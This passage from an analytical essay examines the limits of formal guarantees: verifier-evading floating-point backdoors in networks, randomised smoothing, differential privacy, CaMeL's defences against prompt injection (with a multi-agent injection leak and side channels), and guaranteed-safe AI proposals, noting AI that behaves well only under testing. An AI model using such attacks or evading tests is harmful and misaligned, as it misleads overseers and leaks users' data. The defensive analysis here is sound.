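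Rounding errors can make a verifier's results wrong. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against accumulated error did not guarantee sound results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found efficient ways to produce inputs that contradict two verifiers' results. Even a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly may prove a property only of the network computed with exact real numbers, whereas computers round when they run the network.

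In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed how large this gap can be by adding a few artificial neurons to a network that reads handwritten digits. The neurons compute sums like the one above, and the result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. On one graphics processor, another version failed when it received images one at a time but worked when it received them in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

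They then ran eight well-known verifiers on the sabotaged networks. All eight caught the backdoor that depended on batch size but missed the one triggered by precision and the hardest of those triggered by the order of additions, though none of the environments tested triggered that last backdoor.

These attacks need a saboteur who knows something about where the network will run. In a network that hasn't been sabotaged, I expect rounding to matter mainly for inputs close to a threshold. The results are more worrying for anyone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to vet it. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect that a practical one would need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed precision and order of operations. Its certificates would apply to particular configurations, as seL4's proofs do.

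### Randomised smoothing

Exact verifiers scale poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing works with a classifier of any size because it only needs to run the classifier. It addresses adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but that a classifier gets wrong. The method starts with any classifier f and an image x, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. It adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every number, then uses f to classify the result. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer f is most likely to give under this noise.

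Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every image whose distance from x is less than

*R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).*

Here pA is a lower bound on the probability that f gives its most common answer under the noise, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of any other single answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below with probability p. Distance means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in the image.

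Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, which for two possible answers is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by d/σ. In the example, this value falls from 1.28 to 0 when d reaches 0.64. The top answer then has a probability of exactly one half, so nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f.

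A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can therefore alter each number by 0.64/388, or about 0.0017. That is less than half of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Many ordinary changes are much larger:

| Change to the image | Distance | Within R = 0.64? |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel changes by 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
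| Every value rises by one brightness step | 1.52 | No |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.73 | No |
| A 20 by 20 pixel sticker changes every value it covers by 0.5 | 17.3 | No |
| The whole image brightens by 0.05 | 19.4 | No |

Rotating, cropping or shifting a photograph also changes thousands of values at once, which usually puts the result far outside the radius. The classifier may still handle such changes well, but the theorem does not guarantee it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that this kind of noise certifies only regions of equal radius in every direction, and that researchers have extended the method to other shapes.

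The theorem also covers g, not f, and nobody can compute g exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated pA from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday objects. They accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. For ordinary predictions they used a faster procedure that can run on as few as 100 copies and abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can make it abstain often with a change slightly smaller than R, so even a certified image may get no answer.

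A certified answer can also be wrong, because the theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same. With the noise level best suited to a radius of 0.5, the classifier was right on 67 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images, and both right and certified at that radius on 49 per cent. At a radius of 3, the certified figure fell to 12 per cent. "Certifiably robust" is an accurate technical description, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the classifier resists tampering in general.

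### Differential privacy in fine-tuning

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. A training method M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible trained models,

*P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.*

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. With ε = 8, the limit rises to nearly 3,000 times as likely.

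Training methods that satisfy differential privacy usually add noise, which makes models less accurate. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, report that the best such classifier trained on ImageNet alone was only 39.39 per cent accurate, even with the weak guarantee of ε = 8. Developers therefore often start with a model already trained on public data, mostly from the web, and apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on sensitive data. With pretraining on 4 billion web images, accuracy reached 86.8 per cent at the stronger guarantee of ε = 1.

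In the theorem, D is then only the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model is a fixed part of M and is the same on both sides of the inequality, so the theorem doesn't protect people whose data was used in pretraining.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody should advertise a model as "privacy-preserving" when differential privacy covers only its fine-tuning data. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early language model, on its customers' messages with differential privacy (ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻¹²). A customer, Peter W., types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes the sentence correctly. The company can truthfully reply that it kept its promise, because the number came from the pretraining data. The company is fictional, but GPT-2 really had memorised the phone number of a Peter W., who had included it years earlier with technical documents in a report to the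 government. GPT-2's training data also included material from the web that people never chose to publish, such as a transcript of a private online chat whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can spread online information much further, in answer to the claim that the leak occurred when somebody posted it, before any model existed. They compare this to doxxing, where someone harms a person by gathering scattered details about them and posting them together, even if every detail was already public. They also doubt that the public only needs a better explanation of the guarantee, as another reply holds, since people find differential privacy hard to understand even when it covers all the data.

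The second reply seems stronger than they allow. A label such as "differentially private with respect to the fine-tuning data" would remove the overclaim, but it would not protect Peter W. Protecting him would require pretraining on carefully chosen data or on data whose owners had agreed to this use, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether models trained that way would perform as well.

They also questioned whether web pretraining helps with truly sensitive data, such as medical scans, that differs greatly from web data. Later researchers weakened this objection by getting close to the best non-private accuracy on chest X-rays, though they did not compare their models with ones trained privately from scratch. Their result doesn't change whose data the theorem protects.

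The theorem doesn't protect a model's users either. The largest models run on a company's servers, so users have to send their text or images there, and differential privacy in training doesn't limit who can see that data.

### CaMeL and untrusted text

Prompt injection is an attack on AI assistants that can use tools such as email. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and the assistant's language model follows them when it reads the text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on the model to resist. It places the model inside a conventional program that restricts what untrusted text can cause. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

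1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, a quarantined model with no access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels against security policies before each tool call.

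This design mainly secures control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the assistant's tool calls following a plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new branch.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't make the assistant delete files, because the plan has no such step. But the post might lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The message then goes to the attacker, even though the assistant has followed its plan. A policy could forbid sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources, but it would also block the legitimate request unless the user approved it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against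 Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that frequent approval requests tire users, and that an attacker can try to deceive them too.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies on and off. With them off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model. With them on, every attack failed, but the assistant completed far fewer tasks. In two other tests without policies, the user asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with an instruction for every tool, and the file's contents determined which ones ran. Whoever wrote the file could therefore use any tool without departing from the plan. Control-flow integrity gives little protection when the plan allows everything, just as a proof shows little about a program when any program would meet the specification.

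The CaMeL paper acknowledges several limits. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, it explicitly excludes harm done by text alone, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. It also demonstrates two working side channels against CaMeL itself. A side channel can arise, for example, when a plan fetches a web page only if a private file contains a certain word. The page's owner can tell from the request whether the word is there, even though the request contains no private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose error handling and other features make it hard to guarantee where information flows. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the original paper also listed its lack of formality as a limitation.

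The restrictions also make agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in the original evaluation as comparatively modest. In their own tests of a team of agents on multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They switched off all security policies for these tests, and leaving them on would probably have lowered the success rate further.

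They also found that the guarantee for a single agent doesn't extend to a team of agents. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted text in the database with an instruction to send the details to an outside email address. The coordinator and the database agent handled this text as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as instructions from its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text and added an email to its plan. The system leaked the data even though each agent had kept control-flow integrity. WPA2 failed in a similar way, because the proofs of its parts did not cover what passed between them.

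Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that every team of this kind has the weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted text and the agents can pass on what tools return. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instructions. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The design is better evidence for the guarantee than the zero success rate is, since one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without any protection, and that doesn't show it is immune. With policies switched off, multi-CaMeL still wouldn't stop an attacker from replacing Bob's address with another.

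Nikolaou and colleagues also extend CaMeL, by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. Their program examines every path through a simplified model of the plan, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring the assistant to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. The model allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe plans. Users can have a language model translate rules from English into logic, but they must then check that the translation matches what they meant.

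*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model must write the entire plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. An attacker who controls part of the screen may then be able to choose which branch runs without violating control-flow integrity. The adapted system separately checks what the quarantined model reports seeing and stops the task if it detects an attack. Control-flow integrity does not guarantee that this check will catch every attack.

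## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

The guarantees for CaMeL and for ACAS Xu's networks concern what a program outputs. Some researchers want to go further and prove that an advanced AI's actions will not harm people. Over the past two decades they have called this goal "provably friendly", "provably beneficial", "provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" AI. Most of the proposals come with caveats that these names leave out.

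### Friendly and beneficial AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, used "Friendly AI" to mean an advanced AI that reliably benefits people. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* for MIRI to correct many outsiders' impression that it hoped to prove an AI was friendly. He began with Rabin's encryption scheme and the attack that its proof didn't cover. He argued that no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that a formal specification captures everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no mistake. He expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security because it involves philosophy, which he said humans are "notoriously bad" at.

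Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", adding that without a proof "it definitely won't work". The second claim is much stronger than the first, and the article gives no argument for it.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that people often accused his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, but that he couldn't find the phrase in Yudkowsky's writing. A year later, Muehlhauser added several passages that a reader had sent him. In October 2008, Yudkowsky had mentioned "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. That December, he wrote that the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI was to build a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic".

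Yudkowsky explained his meaning better in a 2005 message. Suppose an AI rewrites its own code 10,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of leaving its goals intact. The chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. By contrast, Yudkowsky wrote that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the underlying logic is consistent. This is a good reason to want proofs about self-modification. However, such proofs would show only that the AI keeps its original goals, not that those goals were good or what the AI will do to pursue them. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had always meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, but readers who saw only the 2008 phrases could hardly have known that.

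Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to make AI "provably beneficial". One way to define this goal is with a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an AI receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The AI does best by watching the person, asking questions and accepting correction, and one could try to prove that such an AI will benefit the person.

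*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, acknowledges that proving an AI beneficial requires assuming a model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. If the model assumes that people choose what they want, an AI could be proved beneficial while supplying cigarettes to a smoker who is trying to quit. The paper also notes that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, can't determine which reward a person has in mind.

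### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, moved the proof from the AI's goals to the machines it would need to use. They proposed three steps:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these into ordinary code that carries a proof that it meets a specification people have approved.
3. Computers, and eventually drones and laboratory machines, refuse to run any code without a valid proof.

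As in Kleppmann's argument for AI-written proofs, the AI doesn't have to be trustworthy. People need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, and the checker can be as short as 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro expected the powerful programs deployed this way to be mostly conventional software, because the inner workings of neural networks seemed too messy to verify.

They applied the idea to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and release it from drones. They wrote that with provably safe infrastructure, the design program would reject anything not "provably safe for humans", DNA synthesisers would not operate without "a proof of safety", and the drones would not fly.

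The paper's subtitle is "The Only Path to Controllable AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The argument for "only" begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation where a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

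If a safety property can't be proved from a set of axioms, it fails in some model of those axioms, but that model need not be the real world. Suppose the axioms for a vault specify that the door opens only when a controller signals it, but not when the controller does so. Nobody can prove from these axioms that the door stays shut at night, because they allow a controller that signals at midnight, though the real controller may never do that. The lack of a proof shows that the real vault is unsafe only if the axioms completely describe the vault and everything that can affect it, and writing such axioms is the hardest part of the proposal. Even when a proof exists, the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee that it is short enough for any computer to find.

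### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with its lead author, Dalrymple, and fourteen others, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows, with a proof or a numerical bound, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

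Proposals for guaranteed safe AI need a world model because harm happens outside the computer. A rule such as "never output these words" concerns only outputs, but proving that an AI's advice won't injure anyone requires knowing what happens when people follow it.

The paper grades approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Level 0 | Some levels in between | Highest level |
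|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | None | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want in every context |
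| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures; 8: tests with a known limit on what remains unchecked; 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8. The world model can be at different levels for different parts of a system, so engineers might describe a sensor very precisely and the people around it loosely.

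Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that tests can't rule out failures nobody has thought to test for. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. They add that an AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

### From the theorem to the world

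A successful proof would establish a statement of this form:

*In world model W, the AI's outputs satisfy specification S with probability at least 1 − ε.*

S might limit the harm an AI does compared with leaving it switched off. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives a formula that amounts to:

*P(someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.*

An AI that stands by while someone dies can satisfy this specification, since that person would have died anyway. The bound also applies to a single deployment, so if 10,000 deployments only just met it, about one could be expected to harm somebody.

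Before anyone can conclude that the AI is safe in the real world with probability 1 − ε, they must also establish that:

- W includes every way in which the AI's outputs could lead to the outcomes that S forbids, including through people and other machines.
- W stays accurate as people and other AIs adapt to the system.
- The system's sensors report the true state of its surroundings.
- S forbids everything that people would consider unsafe.
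- The system that runs is the one somebody verified, and its outputs can't bypass the verifier.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines the world model as needing to cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that matter to the specification. As Cohn argued about VIPER, no proof can show that a model meets such a requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend including uncertainty about the world model W in the calculation. In their simplest example, W has a probability of at most δ of being wrong at each step. If the AI is certain to satisfy the safety specification S in the model, it will satisfy S in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ.

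This bound weakens quickly. If δ is one in a million and the AI acts once a second, the guaranteed probability falls to about 92 per cent after a day and 7.5 per cent after 30 days. Real performance could be much better, since this is only a lower limit, but the proof wouldn't show it. Somebody also has to estimate δ from observation, which is difficult for situations that have never occurred.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

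DNA synthesisers build DNA molecules to order from four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier goals for guaranteed safe AI. Suppose a manufacturer gives its machine a list L of forbidden sequences and proves this about its controller, the program that operates the chemistry:

*For every order, if the requested sequence contains a sequence on L, the controller never issues the commands to build it.*

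Programmers could prove this with existing methods, and the proof would be useful. It would cover all of the about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 units, which are too many to test. If L contains GATTACA, the controller will always refuse TTGATTACAGG.

It will accept GATTACC, however, and whether that sequence is just as dangerous is a question for biologists. Most of what people would want from a safe synthesiser lies outside the theorem:

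| Claim | Does the proof cover it? | What else could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller refuses everything that matches L | Yes | Nothing more, if the checker and the controller's processor work correctly |
| L includes every dangerous sequence | No | Biological research and regular updates |
| The machine makes only what the controller commands | No | A hardware model, and tests of the chemistry |
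| Nobody has altered the controller or the list | No | Seals, tamper sensors and inspections |
| Nobody can make the sequence on another machine | No | Laws or standards that cover every manufacturer |

A one-line summary such as "a synthesiser that provably can't make pathogens" invites readers to assume all five.

In one of its worked examples, the same paper proposes a much harder system, which would reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and accept useful ones. Its world model would have to describe "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for his contributions, said in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". His objection applies to this system but not to a synthesiser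 with a fixed list, which needs no new biology.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson collected the main objections to both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Omohundro and others answered him in a long public discussion.

Dickson's central objection resembles Fetzer's argument about programs. Dickson wrote that, in the physical world, we can hope at best for a guarantee about a rough approximation over a short time. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

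Omohundro replied that engineers already build bridges that last for centuries by following precise rules with known limits. An AI could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows those rules, so nobody would have to trust the AI or a human expert. Another participant objected that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stand. An adversarial AI could look for a design that satisfied every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand such an AI and argued that people need stronger ones. Stronger rules are a reasonable goal, but until they exist, the proof shows only that a design follows the current ones.

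Someone in the discussion then asked how anyone could have proved that the container ship that destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024 after losing power would keep its power. The power supply never fails in a circuit diagram, and a model detailed enough to include every cause of failure would be impossible to analyse. Omohundro conceded that proofs can't prevent physical failures in general. He said the aim was to calculate accurate limits on their probability and to design systems that contain the damage. This is a much narrower goal than making harm "provably impossible", the phrase he and Tegmark had used.

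Dickson also argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that physicists have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary human experience, and that exceptions arise only in extreme conditions, such as near black holes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he wrote with Ben Goldhaber and others, had made a similar point. The point answers an older worry of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a safety proof could become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised".

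Knowing the laws of physics doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because we may still be unable to calculate with them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to discover by observation.

Measurement is a further difficulty. Dickson wrote that proving a piece of DNA harmless could require simulating an entire human body, with its 36 trillion cells, and that nobody could collect the starting data. Omohundro replied that people can often prove limits on a system without simulating it. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring has a constant energy of ½mv² + ½kx², where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from its rest position. If the energy is 2 joules and k is 100 newtons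 per metre, x can never exceed √(2 × 2/100) = 0.2 metres. This limit can be calculated from the energy and stiffness without knowing where the weight started.

Engineers use the same idea to prove that controllers keep machines within safe limits. But nobody has found a comparable quantity for a human body or a society, and one participant doubted that any exists for a large neural network. Omohundro accepted that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict, but thought people could still constrain it.

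Dalrymple and colleagues suggest cautious world models for such cases. The model can include a set of possible behaviours for a person instead of a single prediction, and the verifier must show that the AI is safe for all of them. A larger set is more likely to include what really happens, but it makes proving anything useful harder. For example, if pedestrians in the model may step into the road at any moment, it may be impossible to prove that a car is safe unless it stays parked.

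Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also make a broader argument against the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI could endanger humanity only by making complicated plans that work reliably, which would require an accurate world model, so an AI that powerful would also make accurate world models possible. But the AI would need to understand the world only well enough to find one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that might work. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

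Dickson also doubted that AI would improve formal models in time to help. Omohundro called this the biggest challenge, and cited predictions that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate. He has turned out to be right about proofs, which AI systems now write by the millions of lines, but world models have advanced much less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that sound models of physical laws "remain challenging to construct", and making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply the biological knowledge that is still missing.

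A defender pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues also allow probabilistic guarantees. Dickson answered that these would be of little use against the worst threats, since a synthesiser that makes a weapon 1 per cent of the time is still a disaster. He also suspected that proving even a weak bound would require nearly as much detail as proving a strong one. His first point is persuasive for machines that attackers can use repeatedly, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, but less so for accidents, where cutting the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent prevents nine failures out of ten.

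Another participant raised a problem that affects even pure software. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. Proving that it will never harm anything else requires knowing how every other system responds to it. For example, a harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

Omohundro responded by narrowing the aim. He said he was trying to protect infrastructure from AI by proving that an attacker could not extract a key or take over a power station, rather than trying to prove that an AI would behave well. A sceptic replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and had no full solution for the period before everyone adopts provable hardware.

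### Monitoring the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose guarding against a faulty world model by watching for signs of error while the AI runs. If observations don't match the model's predictions, a simpler backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. They note that switching the AI off is not always safe, for example when it is driving a car. Operators can also verify the AI for a limited period and require a new check before it continues, so that the model doesn't have to predict far ahead.

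Monitoring is a sensible addition to a proof because it can reveal that an assumption has failed. It works best when errors show up early and do little damage at first, as when a power grid drifts from its predicted frequency. The DNA synthesiser wouldn't give such a warning, because a monitor could confirm that the machine built exactly what the customer ordered without detecting that the sequence was dangerous.

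Monitoring can also fail if an attacker controls the sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that someone could hack a video camera and alter its pictures, and they list trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

### Which claims were overclaims

The title of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, "Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI", overclaims. It rules out every way of controlling an AGI without a proof, though some might work. In the abstract, they call proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", which is almost true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. Near the end they are more careful, and write that their vision "may be the *only* guaranteed solution".

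The body of the paper also overclaims in places. It describes hardware that makes violating a rule "provably physically impossible", then calls for readers to develop the formal models of tampering that such a proof would need. It also states that it is "quite easy" to write a specification that forbids access to a computer without valid credentials. That specification would permit a break-in by a thief with a stolen password, because the stolen password is a valid credential.

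In the discussion with Dickson, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark were not proposing to start with the "magical" uses of proof that critics were attacking, such as deciding which DNA is safe. In their paper, they do suggest starting with easier problems like cybersecurity. But they also promise design programs that would reject anything not provably safe for humans, so the critics were responding to a claim in the paper.

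*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is more cautious. Its authors write that their approach "may not be the only route" to numerical guarantees and belongs in a portfolio with testing and other methods. They also say partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, would be valuable even if the most ambitious plans fail.

The name "guaranteed safe" is still broader than their definition. The definition allows estimates that would become accurate only with unlimited computing time, so any such estimate can be wrong when someone uses it. One of their examples is an AI that designs climate interventions that "verifiably stabilise" the climate without harming ecosystems. A reader could easily forget that "verifiably" means according to a climate model.

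Dickson attributed claims to that paper that it doesn't make. He wrote that supporters mostly expected to guarantee failure rates of zero, though the definition explicitly allows a probability of failure. He also counted level 0 of the verifier scale as a kind of guaranteed safety, but level 0 offers no numerical guarantee, and the definition requires one. His criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro's paper better, and he treated the two papers as nearly the same proposal.

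In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making it illegal to build AGI without provable safety bounds, then corrected this to the slightly weaker "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared the proposal to the rules for selling drugs. Drug regulators accept evidence from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds more than it supports requiring proofs.

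### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research. David Dalrymple set out the programme's premises in *Mathematics for Safe AI* in November 2023. He predicted that people would eventually build models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions for human flourishing, but conceded that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible".

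The programme, Safeguarded AI, followed in early 2024 and centred on a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write a world model and a specification, train a controller for a particular job, and search for a proof that the controller met the specification. No one could deploy the controller unless a small, verified proof checker accepted the proof. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full adoption would be worth billions of pounds. On an earlier version of the programme's web page, ARIA promised safety guarantees of the kind people expect "for nuclear power and passenger aviation". Those industries also rely on decades of accident records, which a new AI system doesn't have.

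His larger hope was that governments and companies might agree to use the most advanced AI only with gatekeepers, if gatekeepers could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme for developing the machine learning. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI companies were likely to produce most of the necessary abilities anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every team competing for the money. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

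ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced fast enough to falsify "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't get equally powerful AI without one. Better mathematics could not have closed this gap, which also appears in the DNA example, where a proof about one synthesiser doesn't cover the others.

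Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. In May 2026 Ammann published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. It would build open-source tools for large groups of AI agents to write verified software, and later extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

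In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research areas and moved Mathematics for Safe AI, the area that contained the programme, into a broader area, Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA added a note to *Mathematics for Safe AI* saying that the original beliefs "still hold", that the remit continues in full and that no active funding was affected. The change of direction had come earlier, with the cancellations and the new plan.

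The programme has so far delivered much more theory than deployment. ARIA lists 22 theory projects meant to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled its processes mathematically and identified promising uses, which it is still working with companies to build and test. The original goal was AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and the programme page reports none in use.

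ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. There is good evidence that this kind of work can succeed. Kathleen Fisher, who now runs ARIA, led an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, even aboard a helicopter. A program on a processor is also far easier to model than a patient or an economy.

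The new promises are narrower, but some of the wording is still broad. ARIA says that success could bring widely used software and hardware "provable security", a phrase that has misled readers since Rabin's time. Ammann is more exact, stating in her plan that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The plan funds tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. She also lists as an open question whether the AI systems that do the work will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

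The cybersecurity projects have one advantage over the original plan, which is that the people testing the verified products won't be limited to the attacks that a world model covers. The agency sought a separate team to attack those products with AI tools, at a cost of £2 million to £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*.

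## How much confidence a partial proof supports

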